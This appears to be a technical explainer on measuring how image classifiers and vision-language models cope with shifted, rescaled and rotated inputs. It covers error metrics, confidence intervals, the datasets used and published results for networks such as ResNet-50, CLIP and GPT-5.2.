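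When f is the embedding, they divide the result by the average distance between the embeddings of different images. Without this step, the score would depend on the scale of the embedding, which is arbitrary. Doubling every number in the embedding and halving the weights of the final classifier leaves every label unchanged but doubles the deviation.

The choice of distance can still reverse a ranking. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in equivariance to 45-degree rotations, all on rotated handwritten digits. All twenty reached over 98% accuracy. The equivariant networks' embeddings were more invariant than the ordinary networks' when measured by straight-line distance, but less invariant when measured by *cosine similarity*, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. One likely reason is that the ordinary networks spread different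 digits further apart, which makes the movement caused by rotation small by comparison.

Untrained networks had much less invariant embeddings than trained networks, but much more invariant class probabilities. This is probably because an untrained network behaves somewhat like the constant classifier, with probabilities that hardly react to any change in the image.

### Equivariance error inside the network

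To find the layer where a failure begins, a tester can measure how far each layer departs from equivariance. The test computes a feature map in two ways. One is to run the original image through the network and then shift or rotate the resulting map, which gives T′(Φ(x)). The other is to transform the image first, which gives Φ(T(x)). *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) compares the two maps as follows:

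equivariance error = ‖T′(Φ(x)) − Φ(T(x))‖² ÷ ‖T′(Φ(x))‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared values. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) uses the unsquared length, ‖ ‖, instead. If the difference is a tenth as long as the map, the error is 0.01 with squaring and 0.1 without, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

Interpolation can also add to the measured error. If a layer's map is 16 times smaller than the image, shifting the image by one pixel should move the map by a sixteenth of a cell, so the tester has to interpolate to line the maps up. *A Probabilistic Approach* notes that even fully invariant networks can have a non-zero error for this reason, and reports each network's error relative to that of the fully invariant networks.

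Testing only whole-pixel shifts is a poor way to avoid interpolation. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that such tests miss the aliasing that nonlinearities cause. For example, a half-pixel shift averages two neighbouring values, such as −2 and 4. Averaging first gives 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives 0 and 4, which average to 2. With a whole-pixel shift the order makes no difference, so the measured error is zero.

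Comparing layers is even harder because their maps differ in size. Gruver and colleagues found that dividing a layer's error by the number of values or by the square root of that number led to radically different conclusions about which layers caused the error. Their alternative, the *local equivariance error*, measures how fast the output departs from perfect equivariance as the transformation starts to increase from zero. They square this rate and average it over images and output values. The whole network's error is then a sum of contributions from its layers. But the score covers only very small transformations, so a network with a low local error may still fail when an image is rotated by 30 degrees.

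Cosine similarity is also a weak measure here because all values are zero or positive after a ReLU, so even unrelated maps point in roughly the same direction. The maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although one rises where the other falls. Correlation, which first subtracts each map's average, gives −1. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, found that equivariance scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on correlation.

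### Separating lost information from rearranged information

All these errors require the tester to specify T′, the way the feature map should change. A layer that keeps all the spatial information but rearranges it differently from T′ scores as badly as a layer that has lost it. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) try to separate the two cases. They record a layer's feature maps for a batch of images and for transformed copies, and arrange each set as a table with one row per position in the map. After discarding minor variation, they use a standard technique, canonical correlation analysis, to find pairs of weighted combinations of positions, one from each table, that correlate as strongly as possible.

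The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. It is high if a linear rule could recover the original map's information from the transformed map. The invariance score is also an average, but each correlation is first multiplied by the similarity of the two sets of weights, so it is high only if the information has also stayed in the same place. In a check on deliberately transformed maps, both scores were near 1 when nothing changed and near 0 for random data. Shifts, rotations and resizing kept the equivariance score above 0.85, while the invariance score fell sharply.

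They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, with and without data augmentation by small rotations, shifts and size changes. Augmentation raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and the invariance score in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. So a network can improve on both properties at once. The size of the gain is less certain, because another ResNet-18 in the paper, with the same listed training settings, reached an invariance score of about 0.34. Training runs may vary, or the settings may have differed in some unstated way. The test also used the same range of transformations as the training.

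Kvinge and colleagues had reached a different conclusion for their rotated digits. They found that augmentation made the final outputs more invariant but did not make the layers more equivariant. At least part of the disagreement comes from how the two scores define equivariance. The score Kvinge and colleagues used requires each feature map to rotate with the image, while *SEIS* allows any linear rearrangement.

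Neither result predicts how often labels change. Global pooling discards positions, so a classifier can give stable labels even when its last feature map scores poorly for invariance. Scores from inside the network are useful for diagnosis, but a claim that a classifier is robust has to be based on its outputs.

### How many images are enough

For a yes-or-no score such as worst-case robustness, the usual 95% confidence interval is the measured share p, plus or minus

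1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of images. For DINOv2's 93.45%, taking n as the 1,000 images that Shifman and Weiss state, this is about 1.5 percentage points either way. (A share of exactly 1,000 images would be a multiple of 0.1%, so they must have averaged further or used a slightly different number.) With 50 images it would be almost 7 points. Kvinge and colleagues did use only 50 images and found that more made little difference, but they measured distances, and a distance carries more information per image than a yes or no. The formula is unreliable when there are few failures or none. If none of 1,000 images fails, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

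For consistency, the number of comparisons can't be used as n, because shifts of the same image tend to fail together. In the example of 100 images and eight shifts, treating the 800 comparisons as independent gives 97.5% plus or minus 1.1 points. If the 20 changes all come from three images, the correct margin is about 2.9 points. The tester calculates it by computing each image's consistency separately and using the spread of those 100 values. The tester can also use the *bootstrap*, which draws 100 images at random with replacement, keeps all eight results for each, recomputes the score, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores is the interval. Adding more shifts per image makes each image's value more precise but can't replace testing more images.

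Comparing two classifiers on the same images calls for a paired calculation. Let b be the number of images that only classifier A survives, and c the number that only B survives. The difference in worst-case robustness is (b − c) ÷ n, with a margin of

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose classifier A stays correct on 930 of 1,000 images when they are transformed, and classifier B on 910. Let b be the number of images that only A gets right, and c the number that only B gets right. If b is 30 and c is 10, A leads by 2 points with a margin of error of 1.2 points, so A is very likely better. If b is 70 and c is 50, the margin is 2.1 points and A's lead could be due to chance. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so a report that compares classifiers should give b and c or release the result for every image. The same formula applies to a drop in accuracy if b counts the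 images that were correct only before the transformation and c those correct only after it.

These intervals describe one set of trained weights and don't cover the variation between training runs. The two versions of ResNet50 tested by Azulay and Weiss suggest that this variation can be large. To support a claim about an architecture or a training method, researchers need to train several copies of the model and calculate an interval across them.

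## Testing recognition at new sizes

ImageNet contains photographs of most kinds of object at several sizes. Golf balls, for example, appear both close up and far away. High accuracy on such photographs therefore doesn't show that a classifier trained on ImageNet can recognise objects at new sizes. To measure *scale generalisation*, the correct classification of objects at sizes absent from the training data, researchers have to control object sizes in both the training and test sets.

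### Training at one size and testing at others

In the strictest version of the test, the tester trains a network on objects of a single size, then measures its accuracy on several copies of the test set, each with the objects at a different size. The training must not include random resizing, because that would show the network other sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, ran the test over a wide range of sizes and believed they were the first to do so.

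The test withholds other sizes from training because a person who has seen an unfamiliar object once can usually recognise it from further away. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, argue that a network shouldn't need to see a new object from every distance either. Resized training images are easy to make, and Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, report that they help moderately, but that accuracy still falls at sizes outside the range they cover. The strict test is therefore most relevant when a system may encounter sizes missing from its training set, and less relevant when the developer knows the range in advance and can train on all of it.

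The result is a curve of accuracy against object size. A flat, high curve means that the network generalises, and a peak at the training size means that it doesn't. But a drop can also occur because small images are harder for any network. To separate the two causes, write A(r, s) for the accuracy of a network trained at size r and tested at size s. The drop from the training size is then the sum of two parts:

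A(r, r) − A(r, s) = [A(r, r) − A(s, s)] + [A(s, s) − A(r, s)]

The first bracket measures how much harder the images of size s are, and the second measures the failure to generalise. Suppose a network trained on objects 40 pixels wide scores 95% at that size and 60% at 20 pixels, while another network trained at 20 pixels scores 90% there. Of the 35 points the first network loses, 5 come from the harder images and 30 from poor generalisation, but the tester can't calculate this split without the other network's score.

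The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that halving and doubling the size cover the same distance. On a linear axis, the step from 40 to 20 pixels is half as wide as the step from 40 to 80, so the curve looks steeper on the small side even if the losses are equal.

### Datasets and results for ordinary networks

Few photo collections record the size of every object, so researchers have built datasets for this test from existing images:

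| Dataset | Objects | Training size | Test sizes | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Large Scale | Handwritten digits | 1, 2 or 4 | 1/2 to 8 | Black |
| STIR | Emojis, digits, traffic signs, aerial objects | A third of the test sizes, or all | 17 to 64 pixels | Plain, or the original scene |
| Rescaled Fashion-MNIST | Clothes | 1 | 1/2 to 2 | Black |
| Rescaled CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 1 | 1/2 to 2 | Mirrored photograph |
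| Rescaled STL-10 | Animals and vehicles | 1 | 1/2 to 2 | Mirrored photograph |

Sizes without a unit are multiples of a reference size.

Jansson and Lindeberg built the **MNIST Large Scale** test from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network did not generalise to new sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg also ran copies of one network on differently resized versions of the image and passed all their outputs to a final layer that learned how to combine them. This network generalised no better, because its design did not force it to treat the sizes alike. Taking the maximum or the average over the copies does force this, and networks that did so while keeping the digit centred in every copy scored almost the same over an eightfold range of sizes.

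**STIR** (Scaled and Translated Image Recognition), by Altstidl and colleagues, contains images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one object at a random position and at one of 48 sizes from 17 to 64 pixels. Of its four parts, the emoji part best isolates the effect of size, because the same 36 drawings appear in training and testing. The other three parts use different examples for testing, so the network also has to recognise, for example, a stop sign it has not seen before.

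In one of the four train-test splits, networks trained on all 48 sizes, and accuracy was generally high. In the other three, they trained on the smallest, middle or largest third of the sizes and were tested on the rest. Most networks, including the ordinary convolutional network and several designed to handle size, then lost accuracy steadily with distance from the training sizes, and more steeply towards small objects. Since the same kinds of network did well after training on all sizes, most of the loss must come from poor generalisation rather than the difficulty of the images.

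It is uncertain how far this applies to a network like ResNet-50. The ordinary network in STIR has only two convolutional layers, with 7 by 7 filters, followed by global pooling. Each value in its last feature map depends on a patch of 13 by 13 pixels. That patch covers most of a 17-pixel traffic sign but only a fifth of the width of a 64-pixel one, so the network cannot respond to the whole outline of a large sign. The training sets are also small, with 25 different examples per class for the traffic signs and aerial objects. At each size there are 400 test images of signs and 225 of aerial objects, so at 90% accuracy the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the signs and 4 for the aerial objects, even though Altstidl and colleagues averaged over 25 training runs.

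The rescaled datasets have far more images. *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2024) resized two popular collections of tiny images, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using bicubic interpolation with smoothing. Each collection has nine test sets, with images from half to double the original size. Each test set has 10,000 images, which reduces the margin of error at 90% accuracy to about 0.6 points.

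Their baseline is a convolutional network that builds each filter from a few smooth ripple patterns (derivatives of a Gaussian bell curve) of a preset width. Training determines only how to mix these patterns. Like an ordinary convolutional network, it has no mechanism for adapting to the size of the object. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy was about 93% at the training size and fell rapidly at smaller and larger sizes. The CIFAR-10 curve had the same peaked shape.

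Clothes in Fashion-MNIST already have a black background, so adding more black changes only the amount of empty space. For CIFAR-10, Perzanowski and Lindeberg filled the 64 by 64 frame by mirroring the photograph at its edges. The original photograph covers a quarter of the frame at the training size, a sixteenth at half size and all of it at double size. When a photograph of a dog is shrunk, reflected pieces of the dog surround it, so the amount of mirrored material changes along with the size of the object. Fashion-MNIST gives the cleaner measurement, although its images are much simpler.

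The rescaled STL-10 set, which Perzanowski and Lindeberg added in 2026, has larger photographs, 96 pixels wide in training. Its test frames are 192 pixels wide, so even test images at the original size have a mirrored border, which most training images lack. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trimmed artificial borders from some photographs. They also removed most photographs that were blurry or dark, or whose subject was far off-centre or largely hidden, which cut the collection by about 10%. Accuracy on this set is therefore probably higher than it would be on unselected photographs. They report that regular networks typically fail when tested at new sizes.

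### Why shrinking often hurts more than enlarging

Part of the asymmetry in STIR comes from its design. The 48 sizes are one pixel apart, so the same number of pixels is a much larger change for a small object than for a large one:

| Widths in training | Smallest test object | Largest test object |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 32 pixels | Within the training range | 2.0 times the largest in training |
| 33 to 48 pixels | 1.9 times smaller than the smallest in training | 1.3 times the largest in training |
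| 49 to 64 pixels | 2.9 times smaller than the smallest in training | Within the training range |

A network trained on the middle sizes is tested on small objects that are little more than half the training size, but on large objects that are only a third bigger. It would therefore do worse on small objects even if shrinking and enlarging by the same factor were equally harmful. A fairer comparison would be to train one network at 32 pixels and test it at 64, and do the reverse with another.

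The rescaled datasets do use equal factors, and their results are mixed. The most useful evidence comes from versions of the Gaussian derivative network that run several filter widths in parallel and are, in theory, invariant to size. On Fashion-MNIST, these lost 4 to 7 points at half size and almost nothing at double size. On CIFAR-10, the losses were similar in both directions, at 8 to 10 points at half size and 7 to 9 at double size.

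Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute the losses at half size to missing detail and the coarse pixel grid. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, but only 196 at half size. Enlarging a test image removes no detail, so it should reduce accuracy less. A later experiment supports this. On CIFAR-10, the deeper network from 2026 was about 7 points more accurate than its predecessor at the training size, up to 12 points more accurate on enlarged images and up to 8.5 points more accurate on shrunken ones. The better network therefore avoided up to 5 points of the loss from enlarging but only about 1.5 points of the loss from shrinking, as expected if shrunken images contain less information.

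Missing detail can't fully explain why accuracy falls at smaller sizes. On CIFAR-10, adding more intricate ripple patterns to the filters improved accuracy at the original size and above, but made it fall faster at smaller sizes. The test images were the same, so the extra loss came from the network. Very narrow filters with several ripples don't fit well on a grid of whole pixels. On STIR's traffic signs, the parallel network's accuracy barely changed down to 17 pixels. A sign of that size evidently contains enough detail to identify it, so the networks that failed there were not using the detail available.

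Altstidl and colleagues suggest another cause. Neural networks tend to learn coarse patterns more readily than fine ones, and shrinking turns coarse patterns into fine ones. For example, stripes eight pixels wide become four pixels wide. This may be right, but they did not test it, and the uneven steps in STIR would produce some of the same asymmetry. In photographs, a smaller object also leaves more room for background, which may mislead the network.

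### How random crops change the size of objects

Networks trained on ImageNet have a related problem even when nobody changes the test images. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron and colleagues (2019) showed that the usual procedure makes objects look larger in training than in testing. They proposed a method known as FixRes.

The cause is the random crop. In training, the software picks a region covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and stretches it to 224 by 224 pixels. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224. Take a square photograph of width H with an object of width w, and let σ be the width of the random region as a fraction of H. The object's width at the network's input is

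training: 224 × w ÷ (σH)

testing: 256 × w ÷ H

Dividing the object's width in testing by its width in training gives 1.14σ. If the region covers half the photograph's area, σ is 0.71, and the object is 19% narrower in testing than in training. If the region covers 8%, σ is 0.28, and the object is about a third as wide in testing. The object looks larger in testing only when the region covers more than 77% of the area. σ averages 0.71 when all areas are equally likely, so objects are typically about a fifth narrower in testing.

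To compensate, the tester can enlarge the test images by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.81, from 224 pixels wide to about 277. Touvron and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels did best at a test size of 288, where its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.4% without further training.

The larger input also enlarges the last feature map from 7 by 7 to 9 by 9 positions. Global pooling then averages 81 values instead of 49, and the averages no longer have the distribution that the final layer was trained on. Touvron and colleagues therefore briefly retrained the last layers at the test size, and accuracy reached about 79% with 384-pixel inputs. A ResNet-50 trained on images of only 128 pixels, which takes much less computation, reached 77.1% after the same retraining, about the same as the standard network trained at 224 pixels.

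These gains are small compared with the losses in the strict tests, but they affect how to read a size curve. A network trained with random crops may be most accurate at a test size above the nominal one. If accuracy rises when the objects are enlarged by a quarter, the change may only have brought them closer to their usual training size, so the rise does not show that the network is invariant to size.

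### Large pretrained models

Zero-shot classifiers such as CLIP are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, which presumably show most common objects at many sizes. Testers can't apply the strict test to these classifiers because nobody controlled the object sizes in their training data, but they can still measure whether accuracy holds when the same object appears smaller.

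Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, did this with a dataset called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in front of 20 different backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. From each of these they made 11 more versions, including four with a smaller object, one with a shifted object and one slightly enlarged by cropping. Eighteen CLIP-style models then had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. The table shows the accuracy of five of them:

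| Model, training data and input width | New background | Shifted | Cropped | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI, 224 pixels | 47.9% | 46.0% | 48.3% | 22.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI, 224 pixels | 56.5% | 56.0% | 57.4% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI, 336 pixels | 57.6% | 57.2% | 58.4% | 31.8% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B, 224 pixels | 62.2% | 60.7% | 62.3% | 32.6% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 39.3% |

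The letters B, L and H stand for increasingly large vision transformers, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. DataComp-1B and DFN-5B are filtered collections of captioned images from the web.

All eighteen models lost between 25 and 32 points of accuracy when the object was smaller, while shifting it never changed accuracy by more than 2 points. The effect of making the object smaller was unusually uniform across classes. Accuracy on zebras, for example, fell by only about 5 points on average under the other changes but by almost 30 when they were smaller.

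The result is hard to interpret because "smaller" covers a wide range of sizes. Agarwal and colleagues placed each image at the centre of a canvas up to eight times larger and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill in the surroundings. They don't specify whether the factor refers to width or area. If it refers to width, the original image shrinks to 28 of the input's 224 pixels. For a ViT-L/14 that is 4 of the 256 patches, and the object may fill only one of them. If it refers to area, the image is still 79 pixels wide. They also report only a single average over the four sizes, so the 32.6% could average nearly normal accuracy at the mildest setting and almost none at the most extreme. They don't report checking whether people could still name the smallest objects.

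The generated surroundings are another possible cause. A canvas eight times wider is 98% new material, which may include things that match other class names. In one example, an African elephant near a railway was classified as a "freight car" once it was smaller. Stable Diffusion also filled the borders of the shifted images, where accuracy barely changed, so generated material is not harmful in itself. But those borders covered at most 36% of the frame, because the images were shifted by at most 20% in each direction. A good control would paste the object into the same generated scene at several sizes, including the original.

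Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure the background's influence directly. They hid groups of patches from the model, recorded how much each group contributed to the predicted class, and counted an error as background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the object. For the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, the share of such errors rose from 15.7% to 30.2% when the object was smaller. If these are shares of all errors, background-driven errors rose from about 6% to 20% of all images, which would account for roughly half of the lost accuracy.

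That estimate may be too high. When an object is smaller than a patch, any patch that contains it also contains background, so the method may attribute the prediction to the background even if the model responded to the object. A ViT-B/32, which has the coarsest patches, had the highest share, at 50.7%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches reduce reliance on the background, but larger patches also make the measurement less precise, which could produce the same pattern.

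Increasing the input resolution gives the model more pixels per object, but it helped little. The score of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on smaller objects rose by 3.5 points when the resolution went from 224 to 336 pixels. Going from 384 to 512 pixels lowered the score of a SigLIP 2 model, a newer relative of CLIP from Google, from 37.8% to 36.4%. This suggests that the number of pixels is not the main limit, unless the stored images contained no additional detail.

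COVAR doesn't allow a fair comparison of shrinking and enlarging. Its crops keep 60 to 90% of the image's area, so they enlarge the object by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.29. Accuracy changed by −0.8 to +3.6 points, but cropping also removes some of the background, which may explain part of any gain.

Low-resolution benchmarks instead shrink the whole image and enlarge it again, so the object fills as much of the frame as before but loses fine detail. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 zero-shot models from ten families on 15 datasets. Larger models kept more of their accuracy at low resolution, and the quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models built for higher input resolutions were less robust, as were models given further training for a particular task. A high-resolution model may therefore be a reasonable choice for small objects in sharp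 photographs but a poor one for blurry images, such as enlarged frames from a cheap security camera. Testers should measure the two cases separately.

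## Testing rotation and unusual poses

Rotating a photograph in its plane, as when someone tilts the camera, moves the pixels but shows the same surfaces of the object. Turning the object in depth also changes which surfaces are visible. A classifier can do well on one kind of rotation and badly on the other, so anyone who claims robustness to rotation should say which kind they tested.

### Rotating the picture

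In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and ImageNet, using ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, and filled the empty border with black. Each transformation therefore has three settings: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift.

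They searched for the most harmful settings for each image in three ways:

- **Grid search** tried every combination of 31 angles and 5 offsets in each direction, 775 in all.
- **Random search** tried 10 random combinations.
- **Gradient search** started from a random combination and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's *loss*, a number that grows as the correct label's probability falls.

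The table shows accuracy under the worst settings that each search found:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A single random transformation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the worst of 775 transformations lowered it by about 45. Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. In the grid search, ResNet-50 scored 45.0% with rotations alone and 60.4% with shifts alone.

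On ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy hardly more than one random combination of rotation and shift. Gradient search works well for ordinary adversarial examples, where the peaks of the loss tend to be about equally high. With only an angle and two offsets to adjust, the loss has many low peaks, and the search gets stuck on one of them. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives little direction. Resistance to gradient search is therefore weak evidence of robustness to rotation, and trying ten random combinations is a better test that takes less computation.

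The angles that cause errors don't form one continuous range. A network may mislabel an image at 8 degrees, get it right at 14 and mislabel it again at 20, so testing only the largest angle isn't enough. The grid's angles are 2 degrees apart and its offsets on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart, so it can miss failures too, and ResNet-50's true worst-case accuracy may be below 31.4%.

Rotating and shifting also push parts of the picture out of the frame, which could explain some errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view. ResNet-50's grid accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%, so lost content isn't the main cause. But the border fill does affect accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated and shifted images with black borders scored about 60% in a grid search with black borders, but about 41% with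 mirrored ones.

### What training and voting recovered

Data augmentation with random rotations and shifts raised grid accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but it barely helped on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues also tried two other remedies. In *worst-of-10 training*, the software makes ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower. In *voting*, the network classifies several randomly transformed copies of a test image, and the most frequent label wins. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

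| Training | Unchanged images | Worst on the grid | Unchanged, with voting | Worst on the grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 31.4% | 73.2% | 40.2% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 32.9% | 72.4% | 44.5% |
| Worst of 10 | 76.1% | 52.8% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

The grid includes the unchanged image, so dividing the second column by the first gives the share of correctly labelled images that are still labelled correctly after every transformation. This share is 41% for standard training, 50% for random augmentation and 69% for worst-of-10 training. Random augmentation thus helped more than its 1.5-point gain in the second column suggests, but it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points, possibly because few training images were upright and centred. The network scored higher on randomly transformed images (68.6%) than on unchanged ones.

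Worst-of-10 training didn't have this drawback. Even with voting, though, worst-case accuracy was still almost 20 points below the standard network's accuracy on unchanged images. Voting can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the standard MNIST network, whose grid accuracy fell from 26.0% to 18.8%.

Training against pixel-level adversarial examples does not ensure robustness to rotation. An MNIST network trained that way had 1.2% accuracy in the grid search, so a developer's claim of "adversarial robustness" may not cover rotation.

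### Turning the object in depth

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used computer graphics to rotate objects in depth. They placed 17 3D models, including a jeep, a cannon and a park bench, in front of three backgrounds each. They rotated each object around three axes in steps of 2 degrees, which produced 27,540 images. The images within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline.

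Across 38 networks, accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower in the unusual poses than in the baseline, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. Networks trained on more images generally did better, but SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did not beat Noisy Student. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's augmentation included rotations and SWAG's did not.

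The thousands of images show only 17 objects, so the average drop in accuracy depends heavily on which objects were chosen. Abbas and Deny also kept only objects that ResNet-50 labelled correctly in over 90% of the nearly upright images, which leaves more room for accuracy to fall. Some errors are unavoidable, since a jeep seen from below could be almost any car, but others, such as labelling a cannon as a harp, are not.

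To compare the types of rotation, they also turned objects in the plane of the picture. Most networks were only slightly less accurate when objects turned in depth. Accuracy for rotation in depth was lowest around 90 degrees, where a long object may point straight at the camera. Noisy Student was very robust to rotation of the whole picture but less robust to rotation in depth, so augmenting with rotated photographs did not fully solve the problem.

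When an object was rotated in the plane, the weaker networks were more accurate if the background stayed upright, while the best networks were more accurate if it rotated with the object. Abbas and Deny conclude that an upright background helps the weaker networks identify the object, while the mismatch between object and background lowers the best networks' accuracy. Two further results support this. Rotating only the background made the weaker networks less accurate, and removing the natural backgrounds made only the best networks more accurate.

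Combining transformations made matters worse. Turning an object around all three axes at once cost another 6 to 16.5 points compared with one axis. When Abbas and Deny also shrank the objects, down to about the smallest size they could recognise themselves, the total drop ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result:

accuracy when turned and shrunk ≈ accuracy when turned × accuracy when shrunk

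A network that scores 70% on turned objects and 80% on small ones would thus score about 56% on small, turned objects. Separate tests of rotation and size can therefore overstate how well a classifier will work with a camera that captures small, turned objects.

Accuracy dropped less on real photographs than on rendered images. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from CO3D, a collection of videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that shows mostly usual views. People who film a chair rarely see it upside down, so results on the rendered images are more relevant to rare accidents than to daily use.

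### How people compare

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. The test had 147 rendered images of 51 objects without a background. Each image came with two labels to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
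| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with enough time had no trouble with the rotated objects, so the images contained the necessary information. But Ollikka and colleagues put the networks at a disadvantage by choosing almost half of the rotated images from those Noisy Student had got wrong, and by offering its wrong answer as the alternative. The gap was smaller than in the table, but still present, on the rotated images that Noisy Student had labelled correctly, where the five networks averaged 80.0% and people scored nearly 100%.

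With only 40 milliseconds to view each image, people did about as badly as the networks but made different mistakes. All five networks tended to fail on the same images. For example, they classified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised the stretcher by its overall shape.

Gemini's score shows that a 2024 model could already match people on this test. The reason is unclear. Gemini may have trained on more rotated objects, or its training data may have included the object models used in the test, which were available online.

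### Newer models and what their tests measure

ObjectNet is a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the zero-shot accuracy of five large image encoders on ObjectNet, which ranges from 73.0% to 82.2%. These scores don't separate errors due to pose from those due to the background.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, examined vision-language models and their encoders. They rotated printed and handwritten characters and compared the embeddings before and after. For CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cosine similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then fell, most steeply for DINOv2. The embeddings are not invariant to rotation, although labels computed from them may stay the same.

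They then showed complete models two images and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" This is a different task from classification, which requires a name for a single image. In another test, the models had to name the object in the same pairs, choosing from seven options. The table shows how often they accepted a true rotated copy and how often they named the object correctly:

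| Model | Photographs, copy accepted | Photographs, object named | Sketches, copy accepted | Sketches, object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 100% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 100% | 73.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 100% | 5.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.5% | 100% | 0.8% | 96.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B rejected nearly every rotated photograph as a match for its upright copy, yet it named the object in every pair. So failure to match two images is not evidence that a model can't recognise the object. But the naming scores don't prove that the model can recognise a rotated object, because it also saw the upright copy.

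The rejections partly reflect a tendency to answer "no". With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 accepted 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, and still rejected false matches almost as often as before. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap between photographs and sketches to the models' reliance on familiar objects rather than geometry. Colour may also explain part of the gap. A photograph of a brown dog on green grass is easy to match with its rotated copy and hard to confuse with another photograph, but black-and-white sketches lack these colour cues.

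Their scaling test asked whether two images showed the same character when one was shrunk to 10 to 90% of its original size. All six models answered correctly over 98% of the time for printed Latin letters and over 95% for handwritten ones, but only 74 to 83% for Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. GPT-5.2 recognised all identical Omniglot pairs at full size but only 66% when one copy was smaller. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63% and 62%, so it had trouble matching unfamiliar characters whether or not one was shrunk.

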